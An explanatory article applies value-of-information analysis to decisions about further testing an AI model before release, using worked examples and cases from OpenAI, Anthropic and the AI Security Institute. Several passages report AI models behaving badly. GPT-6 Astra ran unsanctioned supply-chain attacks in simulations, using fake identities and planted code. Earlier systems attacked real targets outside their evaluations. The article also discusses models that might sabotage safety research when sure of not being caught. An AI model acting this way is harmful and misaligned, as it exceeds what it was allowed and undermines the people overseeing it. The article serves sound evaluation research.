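# When another round of AI evaluation is worth doing: value of information before restricting or releasing a system

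## The decision, its possible mistakes and the question of testing further

Value-of-information analysis is a method from decision theory for working out how much a piece of evidence is worth to someone making a choice. An oil company can use it to decide whether to pay for a geological survey before drilling, and the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can use it to decide whether to test further before release. Before a new system goes public, developers and outside bodies run evaluations, which are tests of what the system can do and how it behaves. Another evaluation might uncover a danger that the earlier ones missed, but it also takes staff, computing power and time, and it delays public access to the system. Value-of-information analysis is a way of finding the point at which another round is no longer worth it.

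The decision-maker can release, restrict or hold a system. Releasing it means making it widely available with its standard safeguards. Restricting it means limiting access or adding stronger safeguards as a lasting decision. Holding it means keeping it back temporarily while evaluating it further. When the hold ends, someone still has to release or restrict the system, so a hold can be worthwhile only if it improves that later choice.

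A recent case shows how easily these options can be confused. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it was delaying its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the same step as a choice not to release. A delay for more testing is a hold, and a lasting refusal is a restriction. A delay to retrain the model is neither, because it produces a different system and the gain comes from the repair.

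### Who has to decide

The developer usually decides whether to restrict or release a system. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The same model can require this decision more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, and a developer might ask at each stage whether it has tested enough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use.

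An outside evaluator faces the narrower question of how far to carry its own testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests models from the leading companies, some before release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, said the science was too young for AISI to certify a system as safe, and described a pilot scheme with three tiers. The first tier is automated testing, which takes a few days. If that turns up something worrying or surprising, AISI spends one to two weeks on a mixture of automated and manual work. If necessary, it then moves on to full expert attacks and studies with human participants, which can take several weeks.

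Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models' systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator to keep its demands proportionate. Drawing on workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that there is not yet a clear, scientifically grounded method for telling when requiring an evaluation is proportionate.

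### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines *capability* as what a system can do and *propensity* as what it tends to do. In a capability evaluation, testers make the system try to do a task, while in a propensity evaluation they let it act and observe what it does.

In April 2026, AISI evaluated the capabilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The testers gave the model access to a simulated corporate network and told it to attack. The full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

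The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once inside the network, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expected performance to keep rising with a larger computing budget than the test allowed, so the score is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI has since built another range with no intentionally planted way in, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which is normal when the aim is to learn what a system can do at full effort.

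For propensity, the best recent example is AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. In several earlier incidents, AI systems that were only supposed to complete a cybersecurity evaluation had carried out unsanctioned cyber activity, including attacks on real targets outside the exercise. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, AISI gave it a cyber evaluation, used other language models to simulate everything it could interact with, and switched off the filters that would normally block an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the real target relies on.) Its methods included making up false identities and slipping harmful code into mock open-source software. *GPT-6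 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the frequency of these attacks, which nobody had asked the model to carry out.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that puts models under pressure and offers them dangerous tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. A developer who has measured only what a model can do therefore knows rather little about what it will do. This is common because evaluation has concentrated mostly on capabilities, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out.

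In the simplest case, an evaluation produces either a flag, which reports danger, or a pass, which does not, and neither is proof. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some of the transcripts. People reviewed a sample of these and found that all were false alarms, and the researchers found no sabotage by any of the models. They did not treat this as proof that the models were safe, because a model inclined to sabotage might do so only when highly confident of not getting caught.

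### Probability of danger and expected loss

If tests can err both ways, the decision-maker has to work with the probability that the system is dangerous, given everything known so far. A system is dangerous here if it would cause serious harm after release with its standard safeguards. Developers already make such judgments, though in words instead of numbers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed "preliminary evidence" that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the threshold for the company's Critical level of cyber capability.

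If a system has a 4% probability of being dangerous, then among 1,000 systems with the same evidence, we would expect 40 to be dangerous and 960 to be safe. The most advanced models have no such group of similar systems, so for them the 4% is a judgment rather than a count, but the arithmetic is the same.

How far a test result shifts the probability that a system is dangerous depends on how much more likely the result is from a dangerous system than from a safe one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, and it is easiest to apply using odds. A probability of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. If a result is twice as likely from a dangerous system, the odds double to 2 to 24, which is a probability of 7.7%. If the result is equally likely from both, the odds stay at 1 to 24, even if the test was elaborate.

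The decision-maker can make the mistake of releasing a dangerous system or restricting a safe one. Suppose the first mistake causes a loss of 1,000 units and the second a loss of 50, where the units are an arbitrary common measure of harm and forgone benefit.

| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | loses 1,000 | loses 0 |
| Restrict | loses 0 | loses 50 |

The table shows how much worse each action is than the best one for that kind of system, so the best action gets a zero. Restricting a dangerous system therefore gets a zero, even though people go without whatever the system does well. Adding the same loss to both entries in a column would not change the comparison between the actions.

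The expected loss of an action is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up. At a 4% probability of danger:

- Release: 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.96 × 0 = 40 units.
- Restrict: 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × 50 = 48 units.

If the decision had to be made now, release would be the better choice by 8 units, despite a 1 in 25 chance of a loss twenty times as large as the loss from needless caution.

At some higher probability the preference flips. Write *p* for the probability of danger. The expected losses are equal when

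1,000 × *p* = 50 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%. This is the break-even probability. Below it release has the smaller expected loss, and above it restriction does. Only the ratio of the losses matters for this figure, so a decision-maker who cannot say what a disaster would cost in money may still be able to say that it would be about twenty times as bad as restricting a safe system. The figure does move with that ratio. If releasing a dangerous system lost 2,000 units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to 2.4%, and at 4% the right immediate choice would be to restrict.

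With the original losses, the current probability of danger is just below break-even. The current odds are 1 to 24 and the break-even odds are 1 to 20, so a result slightly more than 1.2 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one would be enough to change the decision to restriction. If the probability of danger had started at 1%, the result would have to be about five times as likely.

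### What makes evidence worth buying

The criterion fits in a sentence: evidence is worth buying only for the better decision it may bring, not for the certainty it adds.

An evaluation that could only move the probability of danger in the example to 1% or 4.5% would not be worth paying for to make this decision. Either result would teach the developer something, and the lower one would be reassuring, but the developer would release the system after both, just as it would have without the test. If the upper result were 10% instead, the developer would restrict the system after seeing it and avoid an expected loss. All of the test's value comes from that result, because the lower one would only confirm a release that was going to happen anyway.

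Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out this idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard gave it a general form in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* attributes one measure of the value to Raiffa and Schlaifer, the increase in expected utility that the information brings, and another to Howard, the most that one should pay for it. The two measures can rank sources of information differently when the decision-maker dislikes risk. They agree for someone who treats a 4% chance of losing 1,000 units like a certain loss of 40, as in the running example. Under that assumption, one can calculate the gain from learning the truth outright, which is the most any test could provide, and the smaller gain from a particular imperfect test.

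This notion is narrower than the one in much of the writing on AI evaluation. Mougan and colleagues weigh an evaluation's burden against its "informational value", by which they mean what it tells the evaluator about the risk. An evaluation can tell the evaluator a lot about the risk and still have no value in the decision-theoretic sense, because the developer would do the same thing whatever it found. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the decision-theoretic sense, proposing that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on it. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every two weeks, while the firm changed its production system three times. The paper takes this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, but concedes that bundling many changes into few updates would produce the same pattern.

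Evaluations can inform more than a single release decision. AISI lists public confidence, better safeguards, progress in the science of testing and government preparedness among the benefits of independent testing. Most of these fit the criterion if one counts every decision the result could change, since a finding that doesn't affect the release may still alter a safeguard or a government's plans. Public confidence fits less well, because a test that reassures people without changing what anyone does has no value under the criterion. Someone who values that reassurance for its own sake has to argue for it on other grounds.

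Developers' published rules for release differ considerably from the calculation above. OpenAI's framework bars deployment of a model that reaches its High capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as the prevailing practice among frontier companies (those building the most advanced systems). Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold, and they often leave out any margin for error in the assessment. Such a rule depends on the test result. The chance that the result is wrong and the harm of restricting a safe system may well have influenced where the company set its threshold, but the public sees only the threshold. The rules can also be vague about repeat testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*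 (2025) scores one developer at 0% for evaluation frequency because its framework doesn't tie new rounds to growth in training compute or to fixed intervals.

Few calculations with explicit probabilities and losses appear to be public. To apply the criterion to an actual AI release, an analyst therefore mostly has to reconstruct the calculation from the decision and test results that the developer disclosed, assume plausible figures for the rest, and see which of those figures would have made another round of testing worthwhile.

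## Step one: find the most that any further evaluation could be worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from using a test that always gives the right answer, immediately and for free, before deciding. Real tests make mistakes, so none can be worth more than this. It helps to calculate the EVPI before comparing particular tests, and doing so is easy because it depends only on the probability of danger and the losses.

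In the running example, a developer who must decide now releases the system and accepts an expected loss of 40 units. A developer who knew the truth would restrict a dangerous system and release a safe one, and would lose nothing either way, so the EVPI is 40 units. Counting cases gives the same figure. In 96 cases out of 100, a perfect test would not change the decision to release, and in the other 4 it would prevent a loss of 1,000 units, which averages 40 units per case.

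At a 10% probability of danger, the developer would restrict the system without any test. That would be a mistake in 90% of cases, at 50 units each, for an expected loss of 45. Here the perfect test would save those 45 units by revealing which systems were safe to release. In general, the EVPI is whatever the better immediate action is expected to lose, which is the smaller of the two expected losses:

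EVPI = min(1,000 × *p*, 50 × (1 − *p*)).

| Probability of danger | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if restricted | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 10 |
| 4% | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 4.8% (break-even) | 47.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 900 | 5 | 5 |

As the probability that the system is dangerous increases, the ceiling rises steeply to 47.6 units at the break-even point, where the developer is most unsure what to do, and then slowly falls. At 50%, the developer is most unsure whether the system is dangerous, but restricting it is so clearly the better choice that learning the truth is worth only 25 units.

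### Why a larger catastrophe stops raising the ceiling

One might expect the value of testing to grow without limit as the possible disaster gets worse. It doesn't. Write *L* for the loss from releasing a dangerous system and *C* for the loss from restricting a safe one. Then

EVPI = min(*p* × *L*, (1 − *p*) × *C*) ≤ (1 − *p*) × *C*,

because the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed either of them. The right-hand side is the expected cost of unnecessary restriction, and *L* does not appear in it. At a 4% probability of danger this bound is 48 units. If *L* rises from 1,000 to 1,200, the EVPI rises from 40 to 48, but if *L* then rises to a million, the EVPI stays at 48.

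The developer can avoid the catastrophe without learning anything, simply by restricting the system. Once the stakes are high enough to make that the obvious choice, all a perfect test can save is the cost of restricting systems that were safe. (An imperfect test can even lose value as the stakes grow, because a pass may no longer be reassuring enough to release on.)

The proof assumes that the developer has only these two actions. If knowing about a danger would let the developer repair the system, and the repair would prevent harm that restriction would not, the table needs a third row and new losses. The EVPI would still be the smallest expected loss among the actions available now, with each loss measured against the best action for that kind of system. But restricting a dangerous system would no longer have a loss of zero, so the bound of 48 would not apply.

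With the original two actions, a developer can reject some proposals without reading their details. An evaluation that takes 60 units of work and delay is not worth doing at any probability of danger, because the most an evaluation could be worth never exceeds 47.6 units. Better questions, more testers or a more realistic setting would not change this. An evaluation that takes 30 units passes this first check, but it may still be too unreliable to be worth doing.

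### Choosing which uncertainty to study

The probability of danger usually combines several uncertainties, and most evaluations address only one of them. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from settling one uncertainty completely while the others remain. Calculating it means finding the best action for each possible answer to that one question, then averaging the expected losses of those actions, weighted by the probability of each answer. The EVPPI is the expected loss of deciding now minus this average.

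Suppose the system in the running example is dangerous only if it has a hazardous capability and its standard safeguards fail to contain it. The developer assigns a probability of 50% to the first and 8% to the second, and treats them as independent, so the probability of both is the same 4% as before.

| Question settled | Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of danger given the answer | Best action | Expected loss |
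|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | present | 50% | 8% | restrict | 46 |
| Capability | absent | 50% | 0% | release | 0 |
| Safeguards | fail | 8% | 50% | restrict | 25 |
| Safeguards | hold | 92% | 0% | release | 0 |

Settling the capability question leaves an average loss of 0.5 × 46 = 23 units, so it is worth at most 40 − 23 = 17 units. Settling the safeguards question leaves an average loss of 0.08 × 25 = 2 units, so it is worth at most 40 − 2 = 38 units.

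Testing the safeguards is worth more here, even though the developer is already fairly confident in them and the capability question is a coin toss. A developer who tests for the capability will find it in half of all systems and restrict them, but 92% of those restrictions will be unnecessary because the safeguards would have held. A developer who tests the safeguards will restrict only the 8% of systems whose safeguards fail. If the two probabilities were swapped, the 17 and the 38 would be too, so the example doesn't show that safeguards should always be tested first. But it does give developers a reason not to choose a test by asking which question seems most uncertain.

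The two values add up to 55 units, more than the 40 that complete knowledge is worth, because answering one question reduces the value of answering the other. Once the developer has settled the safeguards question, settling capability as well is worth only 2 more units. The table also assumes that the two answers are independent. If a more capable model is also better at getting around its safeguards, evidence about one is evidence about the other, and the developer has to redo the table.

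### Claude Opus 4: restricting before knowing

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose between two levels of protection for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules, groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the second level, ASL-2. The policy requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It also requires ASL-3 when the company has not established that a model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic chose to restrict Opus 4, releasing it under ASL-3 while saying that it did not yet know whether the model needed that level of protection.

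Anthropic reported mixed test results in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times. The result was below the first limit, but that limit corresponds to a score of about 70%, which is within the 63% score's margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic judged this too close to rule the danger out.

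Other tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks. A score above 0.8 counted as evidence that a model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, and one between 0.5 and 0.8 meant that more evaluation was needed. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

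More of the same testing would not have settled the matter, because Anthropic was also unsure what the scores meant. It did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how help with a written plan translates into real-world help, and it had funded longer studies of these questions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to a threshold. The company had decided after its previous model to introduce the protections early, partly to have them ready before it needed them and partly to start improving them.

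The protections placed a fairly small burden on users. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and offered exemptions to organizations it had vetted. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how developers screen their traffic, reports that the research version of the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the computing figure is an estimate based on average lengths from 1,000 sampled exchanges. A later design brought the extra computing down to about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries. ASL-3 also included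 more than 100 controls against theft of the model, which took work inside the company but mostly did not affect users.

Suppose that restricting a safe system loses 5 units instead of 50. The break-even probability falls to 0.5%, so at 4% the developer should now restrict immediately, for an expected loss of 4.8 units. That is also the new EVPI, down from 40, so a study that uses up 10 units is no longer worth considering.

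The 5 is an assumption, but Anthropic's reasoning was similar. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the company could not rule the risk out, "we want to bias towards caution". He also said that it did not want to affect customers and was targeting only the most dangerous misuse. Keeping the safeguards narrow limited the burden of caution. Resolving the uncertainty still had some value, since the protections were a daily burden and Anthropic said it would keep evaluating and might remove them, but not enough to justify delaying the release.

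The harm from restricting a system does not always stay this small. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that hand some of Fable 5's queries to a weaker model. The company tuned them conservatively so that it could release quickly, and they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused ordinary medical-exam questions and standard descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases at rates well above 5%, although the researchers could not tell whether the announced safeguards were the cause. If they were, needless restriction now does more harm to medical users, and finding out which safeguards the model needs is worth more.

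### What the critics said

Outside opinion on the ASL-3 decision was divided, though not mainly over whether Anthropic should have tested more. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in adding the protections. Better evidence would probably require laboratory trials, which are expensive and might leave the main question open. Since the protections were cheap by comparison, this is a very clear case for acting without an answer.

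They also found a puzzle in the trial of weapons plans. If people with only the internet score 25%, the threshold for significant additional risk is five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not specify whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no model could have reached the threshold.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic had not fully kept a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise covered both capability thresholds and the tests that would warn of them. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a defined process for changing its commitments. Perrigo made the related point that the company alone judges whether it is keeping to its own policy.

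This criticism bears on the value of information. Because protections were cheap, it was unimportant to know whether Opus 4 needed ASL-2 or ASL-3, but it still mattered whether the model needed ASL-4. If it had, Anthropic would have faced a much more expensive restriction, and a wrong answer could have done far more damage. Anthropic said it could confidently rule ASL-4 out. Its evidence included two days of questioning by a single expert, who found the model about as capable as its predecessor, and a set of biology questions that the company itself called a weak signal. The conclusion may well have been right, but further testing could have been worth more on this question than on the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

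### The research threshold Anthropic could not confidently rule out

By February 2026 Anthropic was finding a different threshold hard to rule out. Its policy called this threshold AI R&D-4, and a model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, but repeated an earlier warning that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic could have ruled it out on benchmarks alone if the model's scores had been low enough, but they had roughly reached the cutoffs.

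The finding therefore rested mostly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it might come close with sufficiently powerful supporting software. In one automated test, experimental software of that kind more than doubled the model's performance.

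Anthropic could have built harder tests, and said that it might. In the meantime it did most of what a positive finding would have required. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and that it had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for its most capable models instead of relying on those assessments alone. If a developer will take the same steps whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, the EVPI of the threshold question is zero for the choice of those steps.

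Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published shortly after the model's launch, estimates a "very low but not negligible" likelihood that the model will tamper with an organization's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. This estimate still depends partly on the model's capabilities, because part of the argument is that the model would struggle to hide dangerous goals or carry out complex long-term plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next model.

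In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the research threshold either, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. By then the company had rewritten its policy, and the new threshold was AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. In November METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic decided that this model was still below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Research speed inside one company may not be quite what the threshold measures, but the estimate is so close to a doubling that a better measurement could plausibly reverse Anthropic's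 finding. The value of that measurement depends on how differently Anthropic would act if the finding were reversed.

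## Step two: value the particular evaluation on offer

A real evaluation misses some dangerous systems and flags some safe ones, so it is worth less than the EVPI. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing the result of one such test before deciding, before subtracting the test's cost. The term comes from statistics, where the evidence is often a sample of patients or machine parts, but the same calculation works for a simulated cyberattack.

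Suppose the developer in the running example can commission an evaluation with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The calculation goes as follows:

1. List the results the test could give.
2. Work out the probability of danger after each result.
3. Choose the best action after each result.
4. Average the expected losses of those actions, weighting each by the chance of its result.
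5. Subtract that average from the expected loss of deciding now.

Of 1,000 systems like this one, 40 would be dangerous. The test would flag 32 of those 40 and 96 of the 960 safe ones.

| Result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Probability of danger | Total loss if released | Total loss if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 32 | 96 | 25% | 32,000 | 4,800 |
| Pass | 8 | 864 | 0.9% | 8,000 | 43,200 |
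| All systems | 40 | 960 | 4% | 40,000 | 48,000 |

The developer should restrict after a flag and release after a pass. The total loss is then 4,800 + 8,000 = 12,800, or 12.8 units per system. Releasing without the test would lose 40 units per system, so the EVSI is 40 − 12.8 = 27.2 units, about two-thirds of the value of a perfect test.

Restricting flagged systems is right even though three out of four are safe, because the 25% chance that a flagged system is dangerous is far above the break-even probability of 4.8%. A developer who restricted systems only when more than 50% sure of danger would release the system after either result, so the test would be worth nothing to them.

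All 27.2 units come from the flags, since a pass does not change the decision. If there is a 50% chance that the developer will act on a flag, the test is worth 13.6 units. Findings sometimes go unused for a while. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* studied, critical failures rose for six weeks after an April update before they fell, which the paper interprets as a problem that had been found but not yet fixed. Health economists adjust the calculation for such cases, and *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) compares methods for doing so.

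The same steps give the value of a test that addresses only part of the problem. In the earlier example with two uncertainties, settling the capability question was worth 17 units and settling the safeguards question was worth 38, so these are the maximum values of any test of each question. A test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate is worth 11.1 units for detecting the capability and 25.8 for detecting failing safeguards. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) points out that an analyst who finds a low maximum can drop the study before working out what data it would produce.

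### The range of probabilities in which a test pays

Now suppose the probability of danger is 30% instead of 4%. Without a test, the developer restricts the system, for an expected loss of 35 units, which is also the EVPI. A flag from the same evaluation would raise the probability of danger to 77%, and a pass would lower it to 8.7%. But 8.7% is still above break-even, so the developer restricts the system after either result and the EVSI is zero.

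*Indoor Air Contamination from Hazardous Waste Sites* works through a similar case: deciding whether to protect a building against vapors that may be seeping in from polluted ground. The probability of seepage starts at 50%, and a positive test raises it to 94%. Protecting the building was already the preferred action, so a positive result doesn't change the decision, even though it is very informative. Any value the test has must come from a negative result, which would lower the probability to about 17%.

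The test is useful only if its result could move the odds of danger across the break-even point of 1 to 20. A flag is eight times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 8. A pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe system (90% against 20%), so it divides the odds by 4.5. A flag can therefore raise the odds to break-even only if they start at 1 to 160 or higher, a probability of 0.6%. A pass can lower them to break-even only if they start at 4.5 to 20 or lower, a probability of 18.4%. The test has some value between 0.6% and 18.4%, and outside that range the developer should ignore it even if it is free.

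A test with a price has a narrower range. Below break-even, where the developer would otherwise release, the test prevents 80% of the harm from dangerous systems and needlessly restricts 10% of the safe ones:

EVSI = 800 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*).

Above break-even, where the developer would otherwise restrict, the test frees 90% of the safe systems and lets through 20% of the dangerous ones:

EVSI = 45 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p*.

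If either formula gives a negative number, the developer ignores the test and the EVSI is zero. If the test costs 10 units, setting each formula equal to 10 gives the new limits, 1.9% and 14.3%. The test is worth the most, 33.3 units, at the break-even probability, so it is never worth buying at a higher price.

| Probability of danger | EVPI | EVSI of this test | Worth buying for 10 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
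| 0.5% | 5 | 0 | no |
| 1% | 10 | 3.1 | no |
| 4% | 40 | 27.2 | yes |
| 4.8% (break-even) | 47.6 | 33.3 | yes |
| 10% | 45 | 20.5 | yes |
| 30% | 35 | 0 | no |

A developer inclined to restrict a system needs a test whose passes can be trusted, which mostly requires high sensitivity. At a 30% probability of danger, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 95% increases the test's value from zero to 16.5 units. At 4%, where the developer is inclined to release, the same improvement adds only 6 units.

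Raising the stakes can also make a test useless. If the probability of danger stays at 4% while the loss from releasing a dangerous system grows from 1,000 units, the value of the original test rises to 33.6 units at a loss of 1,200, then falls to zero at 5,400. Past that point, an 8-in-872 chance of disaster after a pass is too high to accept, although a perfect test would still be worth 48 units. For the worst dangers, an evaluation of ordinary quality may therefore not affect the decision, in which case the developer has to restrict the system or find a much better test.

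### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who maximizes expected utility, free evidence never worsens the expected result of a decision, and improves it if there is any chance the evidence will change the decision. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms traces the idea back to a version Leonard Savage proved in 1954 and to two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

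The proof is short, and the table of 1,000 systems contains all of it. Someone who decides now has to pick one action for every system, so they pick the column with the smaller total, which is 40,000. Someone who decides after the test can pick the smaller entry in each row separately, 4,800 and 8,000. The smallest entry in a row cannot be larger than the entry in any particular column of that row, so adding up the row minimums cannot give more than the smaller column total. For any number of results *k* and actions *j*, write *g*(*k*, *j*) for the probability of the result multiplied by the expected loss of the action after it. Then

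sum over *k* of [min over *j* of *g*(*k*, *j*)] ≤ min over *j* of [sum over *k* of *g*(*k*, *j*)].

The left side is the expected loss from deciding after the test, and the right side is the expected loss from deciding now. They are equal only if one action is at least as good as any other after every result, as restriction was at 30%.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Skyrms had set out several of these, including that running the test must not change the thing under test or the actions available afterwards. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. AI evaluations can break this condition too. When systems under test attacked real targets, as in the incidents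 behind AISI's simulated cyber evaluation, the testing did harm. Holding a release also almost always has a downside, because releasing a system two months from now is not the same action as releasing it today.

Another condition is that the decision-maker will update correctly on the result and then choose the best action. A developer with a fixed rule might not. If company policy in the 30% case is to restrict after a flag and release after a pass, the expected loss is 63.5 units, against 35 for restricting the system without a test. The evaluation was free, but it leaves the developer 28.5 units worse off because the policy releases the system after a pass even though the evidence as a whole still favors restriction. Tying release to a test result can therefore be harmful when a system is probably unsafe, even if the same rule is sensible for systems that are probably safe.

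The theorem also depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts. It fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. But it does extend to observations that only make something more probable, such as an ambiguous transcript that leaves a reviewer somewhat more worried. Skyrms describes a proof of this by Paul Graves.

### How many attempts to run

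Developers can often choose the size of a test as well as its type. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds at some harmful task in 5% of attempts and a safe one never succeeds. A single success then proves the model is dangerous, and the developer restricts it. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the developer releases the model, as it would have done without the test.

The only loss left is from dangerous models that failed every time. The chance that a dangerous model does this is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected loss falls from 40 to 40 × 0.95ⁿ, and

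EVSI = 40 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

| Attempts | Chance of exposing a dangerous model | Probability of danger if all fail | EVSI | EVSI minus 0.1 units per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3.4% | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.4% | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.9% | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.2% | 38.2 | 32.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02% | 39.8 | 29.8 |

The first attempt adds 2 units, and each later one adds 5% less than the one before. If an attempt costs 0.1 units, the developer should plan more attempts until the next one would add less than that. The 59th adds 0.102 and the 60th adds 0.097, so the best fixed number is 59. (A developer who can stop at the first success would spend less, as step seven covers.) The exact number matters little. Planning 40 or 80 attempts would leave the developer within 1.3 units of the best result, but planning only 10 would give up more than half of it.

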